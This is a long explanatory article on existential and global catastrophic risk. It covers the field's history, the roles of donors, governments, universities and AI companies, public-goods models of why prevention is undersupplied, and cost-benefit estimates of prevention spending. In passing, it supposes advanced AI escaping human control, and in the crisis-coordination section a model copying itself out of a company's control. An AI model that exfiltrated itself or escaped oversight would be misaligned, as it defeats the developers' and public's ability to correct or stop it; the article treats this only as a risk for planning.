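# Who should manage existential risk: the roles of movements, governments, universities and industry

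## What is existential risk, and who works on it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent worldwide tyranny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into academic debate with a 2002 paper. Over the next two decades, a small network of philosophers, researchers and donors built a field of study around it and founded many of the field's institutions. Governments, United Nations agencies and AI companies have since taken up parts of the work, and people inside and outside the network now disagree about who should be in charge.

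### What the terms cover

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but from which recovery may be possible. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review by two Cambridge researchers for the UN's disaster office, lists several thresholds that have been proposed. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković set theirs at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit, chose 10% of the world's population in 2016. In 2022 the risk researcher Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed 25%, to reserve the term for disasters without historical precedent.

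These thresholds are far apart. Covid-19 killed between 7 and 20 million people, according to the figures in the review, so it may well pass the lowest one. A catastrophe that killed 10% of the people alive today would kill more than 800 million. Even the 1918 influenza killed only 5.4% of humanity at the highest estimate. The 10% threshold has become a common shorthand, though Sundaram and Mani call it arbitrary.

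The definition of existential risk is also unsettled. In the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2022), Congress defined it as the potential for human extinction, which leaves out permanent tyranny. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds the notion not completely clear and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). The Oxford researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord had argued for expected value in 2015, using the example of a global totalitarian state that eventually falls. Humanity keeps its potential in this example, but the odds of a good future drop sharply when the regime takes power, and they wanted the definition to account for that drop.

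Most of the debate concerns three technological dangers. Advanced AI could escape human control and pursue goals that nobody intended, or give a small group the means to do enormous harm. An engineered pandemic would begin with the deliberate or accidental release of a pathogen altered to spread more easily or kill more people than natural ones do. Nuclear war would kill first through blast and fire, then perhaps through famine, since soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. Official lists are longer. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* also includes climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

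In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, with AI contributing about 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics about 1 in 30. These are one philosopher's considered guesses. Ord attaches "significant uncertainties" to them, and critics have objected that they reflect too little of the evidence. Such estimates also depend on how the risk is defined. Ord gives volcanoes 1 in 10,000, and the volcano researchers Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani have responded with 1 in 6. Both could be right, because Cassidy and Mani count eruptions big enough to threaten civilisation, while Ord counts only those that would permanently end humanity's prospects. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) points out more generally, in *Extinction of the human species*, that only some global catastrophes would lead to extinction.

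### Effective altruism, longtermism and the founding movement

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, using evidence and reasoning, and to act on the answer. It took shape after 2009, when Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Most of the early effort went into global poverty, especially tropical diseases such as malaria. Effective altruists choose between causes by asking how important, neglected and tractable each problem is, so they may not choose the most likely disaster. Beard and Torres (2024) explain in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field up to 2020, that many effective altruists chose AI over climate change or nuclear security partly because so few people were working on it.

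Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority; strong longtermism holds that it outweighs nearly everything else. The argument is that people who live later matter as much as people who live now, that there could be vastly more of them, and that extinction would prevent all of them from living. Bostrom made the most extreme version of the calculation. If there is a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵⁴ years of life, counting simulated minds, the expected total is 10⁵² years. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or one part in 10²⁰, would then add 10³² expected years, whereas all the people now alive have fewer than 10¹² years left in total.

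Some readers take that result as a reason to put preventing extinction ahead of every other cause. Others think it discredits the premises, because the same reasoning implies that you should obey a stranger who promises astronomical benefits and is almost certainly lying (philosophers call this Pascal's mugging). One can also reject the idea that possible people have any claim on us. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

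Effective altruism and longtermism do not entail each other. An effective altruist who pays for malaria nets may have no interest in the far future, and a longtermist may never have joined a movement. People can also worry about extinction without holding either view. The EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, distinguishes people who find the present level of risk unacceptable from those who care because of the long-run future. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe within a century supports the first group's concern without any appeal to future generations, because such a catastrophe would threaten people already alive.

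A third strand is the rationalists, an online community concerned with clear reasoning and, from early on, with AI. It grew up around blogs such as Overcoming Bias, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006. "The founding movement" is a convenient name for the overlapping network of effective altruists, longtermists and rationalists that built most of the early field. Ord belongs to it by almost any definition. The cosmologist Martin Rees, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, instead came to the field as a scientist alarmed at what science might do. Beard and Torres judged in 2020 that effective altruists with longtermist convictions made up a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority". Both had worked in the field, but this was their impression, and they offered no count.

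### Three waves

Scientists were warning about human extinction long before the study of existential risk had a name. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and added the Doomsday Clock two years later. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, which led to the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled nuclear winter. Most of these people worked on one danger at a time, usually one that their own field had helped to create.

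Beard and Torres date the unified study of existential risk to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which treated all the dangers as one subject. They divide what followed into three waves.

The first wave was transhumanist. Transhumanists want people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and Bostrom combined that hope with a form of utilitarianism that adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live. With 10¹³ stars in our supercluster of galaxies and 10¹⁰ people per star, 10²³ people could be alive in a single century. On this view, it is an existential disaster if humanity survives but never develops further, and Bostrom's 2002 classification called such outcomes "crunches". The technologies that might make the larger future possible were also the ones most likely to destroy it, so the first wave studied how to develop them safely and seldom asked whether to develop them at all.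 Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Beard and Torres think the wave's values limited its reach, because most people don't share the goal of filling the galaxy with posthumans.

Effective altruism drove the second wave. It dropped the commitment to transhumanism, kept the aim of maximising value, and introduced expected-value reasoning and a habit of assigning probabilities. It also brought money and recruits. Effective altruists supported existing centres, helped to found new ones, including the Cambridge centre in 2012, and backed policy groups working on nuclear weapons and biosecurity. Even Beard and Torres, who have many criticisms of the wave's philosophy, consider these added resources perhaps its most significant contribution.

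The third wave, which Beard and Torres trace to about 2014, is pluralist in its ethics and draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers spend less time on what triggers a catastrophe and more on why a society would fail to cope with it. In 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge gave the example of an asteroid, which would cause a global catastrophe only if nobody could deflect it, the dust spread around the world, and the food system then failed. Preventing any of these would help, and a sturdier food supply would be just as useful after a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann has pressed the field to look at slow, messy problems such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity, which had attracted far less interest than superintelligent machines. Third-wave work is less precise because many of its researchers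 use "existential risk" loosely or avoid the term.

Beard and Torres don't claim that each wave replaced the one before, and they note that many scholars moved between them. They acknowledge belonging to the third wave themselves. Émile Torres is also a prominent critic of the first two, and wrote an essay called "Against Longtermism" in 2021. In 2023 Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and three related outlooks. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their argument that this bundle motivates much of the race to build human-level AI and has its roots in eugenics. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything. Beard and Torres's history is fairer to the earlier waves than the polemics are, but it still presents their own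 wave as the latest stage.

### Who works on it now

The institutions have changed a good deal since that history stops. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. In December 2022 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risk together with more than a dozen other parts of the government, and to report every ten years. The UN's disaster office published a briefing on the subject, UNDRR's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023). A rough map of the actors looks like this:

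| Kind of actor | Examples | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Global Challenges Foundation, Jaan Tallinn | Pay for research, training and advocacy |
| Campaign groups | Future of Life Institute, PauseAI, International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons | Press governments and the public for limits on dangerous technology |
| University centres | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (Cambridge), Center for Human-Compatible AI (Berkeley), Center for Health Security (Johns Hopkins) | Research, teaching, advice to governments |
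| Independent institutes | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, RAND | Research outside universities |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute, NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office | Test technology, track hazards, plan responses |
| International bodies | World Health Organization, International Atomic Energy Agency, UNDRR | Set common rules, inspect, coordinate |
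| Frontier AI companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Train the most capable AI models, and do safety research on them |

National governments are involved in several of these rows. They are the main actors on nuclear war because they and their armed forces own the weapons and decide whether to use them.

The rows of the table overlap. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a donor, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre and an early investor in Anthropic. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a longtermist non-profit, funded the literature review and the survey that partly underpin the briefing from UNDRR, a UN agency. The briefing discloses this funding near the front, but such overlaps make it hard to separate the founding movement from the official institutions.

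Academic research on existential risk is a small field and mostly Western. Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents on "existential risk" in the Scopus database up to 2024, and 131 on "global catastrophic risk". Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of the recent literature, and authors in Africa for 1.1%. The search covered only English-language work and missed reports, forum posts and privately shared drafts, which make up much of the field's output. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, report considerable growth over two decades. Sundaram and Mani write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, but their appendix lists centres at Kyoto and Peking universities as mainly dedicated to them, so the claim is too strong, at least for Asia.

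### Leading, paying and deciding

Asking who should manage existential risk can mean asking who should lead, who should pay or who should decide. Leading means spotting the dangers, setting the research agenda and persuading others to act. Deciding means having the authority to forbid an experiment, block the release of an AI model or bind a country to a treaty.

Different people have often done these jobs. When biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, they raised the alarm themselves, put off some of their own experiments, and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions. Sundaram (2023) recounts in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that their recommendations became the basis of much American regulation. The scientists acted first, but turning their advice into rules required public authority. That kind of authority can itself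 be limited. The director-general of the World Health Organization decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, but the temporary recommendations that follow are not legally binding on any state.

Funding is a separate role from leading research or making decisions. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Existential Risks* (2017) argued that reducing these risks is a global public good, a benefit that reaches everyone whether or not they paid, and that individual nations will therefore tend to spend too little on it. Private donors can fill some of the gap, but it doesn't follow that they should decide how much danger everyone else has to live with. Beard and Torres complain that the field has drawn on a small and rather uniform group of people. That is a serious objection to letting the group decide for humanity, a weaker one to letting it continue leading the research, and hardly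 an objection to taking its money for work that someone else directs.

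## Why can no single kind of actor do the whole job?

Preventing global disasters is a global public good, so a nation that acts alone pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. A coalition or a generous donor can sometimes overcome this problem. But some of the work can succeed only as far as the most careless participant allows, and some requires powers that donors and companies don't have.

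### Why prevention is undersupplied

Suppose a project to prevent a global disaster costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country that receives 4% of the benefit would gain $4 billion but spend $10 billion if it paid alone, so it declines, even though the world would come out $90 billion ahead. A coalition whose members together receive 60% of the benefit would gain $60 billion for the same $10 billion, so it funds the project.

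Holding that coalition together is harder. If it has fifteen members with 4% each, every member pays about $670 million and gains $4 billion. Any member could leave and keep its $670 million, and the other fourteen would still find the project worthwhile. A group of three such countries would be more stable. Together they would gain $12 billion, but if one left, the other two could expect only $8 billion and would give up. Each of the three therefore has a reason to stay, but every country would prefer that three others do it.

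A country that receives 25% of the benefit gains $25 billion, so it can pay the whole bill without partners. The economist Mancur Olson called actors who gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do a "privileged group". Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that great powers might play this part in AI safety, but warn that great powers acting separately could also speed up a race.

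Many of the people who benefit may not have been born yet, which Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) makes the undersupply worse. Suppose nine-tenths of the $100 billion benefit goes to future people and governments count only the living. The 60% coalition would then gain $6 billion from a project that costs $10 billion, so it would decline. Even a perfect agreement among all of today's governments would only break even, because everyone alive today would gain $10 billion in total.

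Disasters without precedent also attract little attention. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, contrasts them with the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery. Fishers can watch their catch shrink and agree on limits, but nobody can learn from extinction in that way. CSER, the Cambridge centre, lists three causes of neglect in its summary of Wiener's argument, also titled *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. People overlook dangers they can't recall, an effect Wiener calls the unavailability heuristic. They grow numb as the number of victims rises. And the threat of punishment deters too little, because a large enough catastrophe would destroy the courts.

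The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) illustrates this numbness to scale with a 1992 study in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups answered $80, $78 and $88 respectively. A survey about birds is weak evidence of how a finance ministry sets its budget, but ministers answer to voters who think this way.

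Expert warnings may not help much. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models an expert who cares only about social welfare and advises people who each contribute to a shared harm. They have reason to suspect the expert of exaggerating, because the expert wants each of them to cut back more than is in their own interest. When there are many of them, they ignore the advice. The result assumes that nobody can check what the expert tells them, so evidence that outsiders can verify should persuade people more than the expert's authority.

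### Why donors often move first

The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models a good that depends on everyone's combined effort. In the model, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all of it, and the rest free ride. A donor who cares about strangers counts the whole world's gain as a benefit, so their ratio can be much higher than any government's.

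Suppose a $500 million pilot has a one in ten chance of persuading the coalition to pay for the $10 billion project. To a donor who values everyone's gain equally, the pilot is worth a tenth of $90 billion, or $9 billion. To a country that receives 4% of the benefit, it is worth at most a tenth of $4 billion, or $400 million, which is less than the pilot costs.

Donors can end up funding the work alone, however. In Varian's model, a participant who cares far more than the others can't credibly threaten to stop, so the others can safely leave the work to them. The model assumes that one participant's effort is as good as another's, which is only sometimes true. A philanthropist can pay for research into dangerous AI models but can't order a company to stop training one, so some of the work won't get done if a government leaves everything to philanthropists.

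### How contributions combine

In the usual theory of public goods, the total supply is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) that a community's protection may instead depend on the largest or smallest contribution. The economist Scott Barrett applied these distinctions to states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) and added mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they should not do.

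When the result depends on total effort, one contributor's work can replace another's. Much AI safety research is roughly like this. A hundred teams looking for dangerous behaviour in models will find more than ten would, whichever country pays them. Each contributor is tempted to leave the work to others, but treaties can overcome that temptation. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did this partly through trade sanctions on countries that stayed out. In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) adds that cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals helped.

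Asteroid deflection depends on the best single effort, because one successful mission protects everybody. For AI, Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification, might work similarly. One rich country could supply a good of this kind alone, yet Hirshleifer found that undersupply is worse for such goods than for those that depend on total effort. When several rich countries could supply the good, each may wait for another to do so.

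Suppose two countries each receive 25% of the benefit from the $10 billion project and must decide whether to pay for it without consulting each other. Each gains $15 billion if it pays and $25 billion if only the other pays. In the symmetric equilibrium, each pays with 60% probability, so there is a 16% chance that neither does. With four such countries, the chance that nobody pays rises to 29%. Talking to each other would solve most of this problem, and there should be time to talk if the asteroid is years away.

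Polio eradication depends on the weakest link, because the disease survives as long as one country fails to stop it. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply a public good less in such cases, since anyone who contributes less loses the benefit too. Laboratory results in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* support this. Harrison and Hirshleifer had players contribute in turn and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

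Mutual restraint prevents nuclear war. A state that refrains from a nuclear strike gives up a possible advantage and has to trust its rivals to do the same. An agreement not to build a certain kind of AI system would pose the same problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two competing developers, finds that even a developer that fully accounts for its own ruin deploys earlier than is best for society, because it ignores the ruin of its rival. Uncertainty makes restraint harder. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments with climate games in which cooperation collapsed when players no longer knew where the catastrophic threshold lay.

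### Ten developers

Building advanced AI safely is close to a weakest-link problem. If ten developers each have a 99% chance of getting through some period without causing a global catastrophe, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten get through is 0.99^10, or 90.4%.

| Safety of each developer | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All ten at 99% | 90.4% |
| One at 99.9%, nine at 99% | 91.3% |
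| One perfect, nine at 99% | 91.4% |
| All ten at 99.9% | 99.0% |

If ten developers pose roughly equal risks, one that makes itself perfectly safe removes only about a tenth of the total danger. It might reduce the danger more by publishing its safety methods or supporting rules that bind the other nine.

Under a strict weakest-link rule, improving one of ten equal developers would achieve nothing. Here it achieves a little, so the example is what Cornes (2007) calls a "weaker-link" situation, of which the weakest link is the extreme case. Improving the weakest developer still helps most. If nine developers are at 99.9% and the tenth is at 90%, the overall figure is 89.2%. Making one of the nine perfect raises it to 89.3%, while bringing the tenth up to 99% raises it to 98.1%.

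The calculation assumes that developers fail independently. If all ten rely on the same safety technique and it has a flaw, they will tend to fail together, and the overall figure will be nearer 99% than 90%. With twenty independent developers at 99% each, instead of ten, the figure would fall to 81.8%.

Hirshleifer's reassuring result about weakest links doesn't carry over easily to AI. In Varian's version, identical participants choose the socially best level of effort without outside help, but everyone a failure would harm is also a participant. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm don't build AI and have no effort to contribute. Developers also differ in what safety costs them, and in Varian's model the participant with the least to gain from extra care, relative to its cost, sets the level of safety for everyone.

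Varian also asks what kind of legal liability would lead participants to take enough care. When total effort counts, liability works if it falls on the participant who could have prevented the failure at the lowest cost. In the weakest-link case, a court has to set a standard of care and charge those who fall short of it, because making people pay for the harm they cause isn't enough.

A penalty imposed after an existential disaster comes too late, since there may be no court left to impose it. Developers have to be penalised for breaking a standard before any disaster happens. Somebody therefore has to write the standard, somebody has to check whether developers meet it, and somebody needs the power to punish those that don't. An agreement between states may have to be self-enforcing. The models in *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) show that self-enforcing agreements are possible for weaker-link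 goods and can improve on what states would achieve by acting separately.

### Which jobs need which powers

Those three tasks are only part of the work. The table below matches seven jobs to six powers. Coercion is the ability to compel others, usually through law. Access is the ability to examine the AI model, laboratory or weapon in question. An independent body has little to gain or lose from what it finds, and a legitimate one has an accepted right to decide for others.

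| Job | Money | Coercion | Expertise | Access | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a danger | Useful | – | Essential | Useful | Useful | – |
| Basic research | Essential | – | Essential | Useful | Useful | – |
| Setting standards | Useful | – | Essential | Useful | Essential | Essential |
| Enforcement | Useful | Essential | Useful | Essential | Essential | Essential |
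| Verification between states | Useful | – | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Building safely | Essential | – | Essential | Essential | – | Useful |
| Scrutiny | Useful | Useful | Essential | Essential | Essential | Useful |

The work in the top two rows has the fewest requirements, which helps explain how a small network of researchers and donors could start the field. A few specialists can notice a danger with little money and no official standing, as the biologists who met at Asilomar did. Basic research costs more, and for AI it often requires access to models that companies own. Blomquist and colleagues also describe a "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for understanding a model may also help people build more powerful ones, so companies and states have a reason to keep some safety research to themselves.

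The founding movement's strengths count for less further down the table. A company that writes its own standard will be tempted to choose one it already meets, and a donor who writes the standard has no obvious right to bind anybody. Enforcement requires the force of law. Verification between states has no entry under coercion because nobody can safely force an inspection on a nuclear-armed country. Inspectors need each side's consent, and each side must believe that they aren't working for the other.

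A powerful state comes closest to having all six powers, since it can raise taxes, hire scientists and make companies submit to inspection. But its laws stop at the border. If a state raised seven of the ten developers to 99.9% while three abroad stayed at 99%, the overall figure would be 96.4%. That would be a large improvement, but most of the remaining danger would be outside the state's control. A state also cannot be a neutral inspector of its rivals or an independent critic of its own conduct, and if it builds advanced AI itself, it has the same conflict of interest as a company.

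Experts on AI also divide the responsibility. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. It defined responsibility by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The panel gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, including governments, regulators and standards organisations. It judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. These opinions about who should act don't show that either group would do it well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also concludes that coalitions are often better placed to address AI risks than individual companies or countries, though its contributors disagree about which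 research should come first.

### When several actors share a job

The roles overlap more than the table shows. Companies do basic research, universities advise on standards, and campaign groups sometimes notice dangers that regulators have missed. Some of this overlap is valuable. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the serious flaws in a safety plan. An equally good second reviewer, working independently, would catch 80% of the rest, bringing the total to 96%. But if both run the same tests and have the same blind spots, the second will find nothing new.

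Two reviewers can even do worse than one. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only half of the flaws, together they catch 75%, which is less than one careful reviewer might catch alone. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could similarly make it everyone's responsibility and so weaken the pressure on the leading developers and states. They suggest building on national and regional rules first, partly because it is clearer at those levels who is accountable for a failure.

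A job can also end up with nobody doing it. Mengesha argues that this has happened with crisis coordination, which isn't in the table and probably deserves a row. Frontier AI companies have policies on when to hold back a model, but these mostly cover each company's own decisions. They leave open who would do what if, for example, a model copied itself out of a company's control but wasn't powerful enough to reach the thresholds set for the worst case. AI companies, cloud providers, power grid operators and several government agencies might all have to act, and none of them has authority over all the others.

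Other fields assign such roles in advance. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a time limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so that officials needn't argue about terms during an emergency. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the owners of critical infrastructure in each sector. Roles are harder to assign for AI because its dangers cross sectors and may unfold faster, and there are few past incidents to learn from.

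Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies and public agencies would file plans for what they would do in particular scenarios, so that a coordinator could find the gaps beforehand. Filing a plan takes little effort, and a company might not follow it when the time came. The proposal therefore includes bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act as promised, and collecting them would require a public authority with the legal power to do so.

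## How much should society spend on prevention?

People who argue about who should pay for prevention assume that it is worth the money. Governments already check this for car safety and air pollution measures by estimating the value of a statistical life, which is the total that a large group of people would pay for small cuts in risk that save one life among them on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the value is $10 million, close to the figures that American agencies use. A measure passes if it costs less than the value of the lives it is expected to save.

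Several researchers have extended this test to global catastrophes and concluded that governments should spend far more than they do now. Their estimates of the right amount range from a few hundred billion dollars over a decade to most of the world's consumption, partly because they make very different assumptions about how much the spending would reduce the risk.

### A $400 billion programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), Shulman and Thornley ask whether the United States should pay for a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a far higher threshold than the common 10% of humanity. Both have ties to the founding movement. When the paper came out, Shulman advised Open Philanthropy and Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities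 Institute. Their main calculation nevertheless gives no weight to the far future.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" starts from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the risk of at least one is about 17%. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is about 1.85% per decade. The world will probably have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe that killed at least 5 billion would kill at least five-ninths of them. An average American's chance of dying in one within ten years is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

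Most of the programme's money would go to pandemic prevention, including prototype vaccines, protective equipment and a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater. Smaller sums would pay for nuclear measures and for research on AI safety and governance. The listed items cost $319.6 billion in total, and Shulman and Thornley allow $400 billion for the whole programme. They assume it would cut the risk of a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which means it would have at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing one.

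Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets all the benefits ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

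| Cut in risk | Value of a life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points, counting only Americans alive today | $7 million | 7% | $517 billion | $1.29 |
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | $1.62 |
| 0.5 points | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | about $8 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | about $20 |

The bottom two rows use the 0.5-point cut that Shulman and Thornley think more likely. They describe the benefit as more than five times the cost in the third row and more than twenty times in the fourth. All four rows exclude the lives saved in other countries and the smaller disasters the programme would also prevent.

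Under the cautious assumptions, the programme would break even by removing 0.062 points of risk, about one-thirtieth of the decade's total. That seems fairly easy to achieve. The preferred figure of 0.5 points is more than a quarter of the total, which is a lot to expect from the listed measures.

The spending is also not proportional to the risk. About $300 billion of the itemised $320 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures. The AI research would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, while the pandemic measures would have to achieve about thirty times as much to justify their cost.

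The pandemic measures have a second justification. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, or a probability of about 1% a year. Lowering that to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. This argument is probably the most secure part of the case because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. But it assumes that the measures would prevent one such pandemic in five, which Shulman and Thornley say "seems easily achievable" without offering evidence.

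### What a democracy could accept

Shulman and Thornley also favor cost-benefit analysis for a political reason. Strong longtermism could justify enormous sacrifices today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government that followed it might build underground colonies whose residents never leave, pay researchers to avoid slightly risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all. Voters would remove such a government from office. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety, so it rarely justifies spending much more than is in their interest. American agencies have also had to use cost-benefit analysis for major regulations since the Reagan administration.

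Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little if governments funded only the measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. The measures that do most to prevent extinction, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, already pass. Later measures achieve less because earlier ones have removed part of the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. If safer research would halve the first probability and early detection would halve the second, either measure alone would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Adding the other would then reduce it by only 0.25.

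That example shows that returns diminish, but not how fast. The claim that the ordinary test would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as a strong longtermist policy is a judgement, and the paper doesn't estimate the difference. The two policies would also divide the money differently. Ord puts the risk of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the risk that one permanently ends humanity's prospects at only 0.1%. A strong longtermist would therefore move money from preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics.

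Refuges are the hardest case for the compromise. A bunker stocked to help survivors rebuild civilisation would save very few of the people alive today, so it would do badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. The Department of Justice has done something similar by counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for the long-term future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

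Longtermists can therefore campaign for measures that pass the ordinary test, since nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world but individuals rarely have much incentive to work for one. They can also try to persuade other people to care more about the distant future. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 50% among those asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% among those asked to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today.

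Shulman and Thornley also want longtermists to commit, in private as well as in public, to asking governments to spend no more than citizens are willing to pay. Otherwise people might reasonably fear that longtermists in power would sacrifice the present to the future.

A policy can have a favourable cost-benefit ratio and still lack public consent. Rose-Ackerman, in *The Limits of Cost/Benefit Analysis When Disasters Loom*, points out that cost-benefit analysis treats all costs and benefits equally, while real policies must divide the costs between taxpayers, companies and the people whose homes are affected. She thinks the method's limits are especially obvious when the aim is to prevent disasters, and recommends that states ask the public. Shulman and Thornley could accept much of this, because they offer a rule for which measures to fund and say little about who should bear the cost.

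### Jones's formula

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of GDP a selfish population should spend on reducing the risk from AI alone. He begins by comparing AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, so the comparison shows only that societies sometimes give up this much.

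In the model, a person with income y spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The probability of extinction is δ(x), which falls as x rises. If V is the value today of surviving into the future, the person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × V

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption. At the best level of spending, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety makes no difference:

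u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less, and the right side is the extra chance of survival multiplied by the value of surviving. Now let η be the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, so that −δ′(x) equals η × δ / x. Substituting this and rearranging gives

x / c = η × δ × V / (u′(c) × c)

If s is the share of income spent on safety, x / c is the same as s / (1 − s). The last term on the right is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. So the condition is

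s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Jones tries some cautious numbers. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times average American consumption of $56,000 a year. An effectiveness of 0.01 is modest, because doubling the spending would only lower a 1% risk to about 0.993%. With that effectiveness and a 1% risk, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. The best share is then just under 1.8% of GDP, or about $500 billion a year for the United States, which the small field of AI safety could hardly absorb at once.

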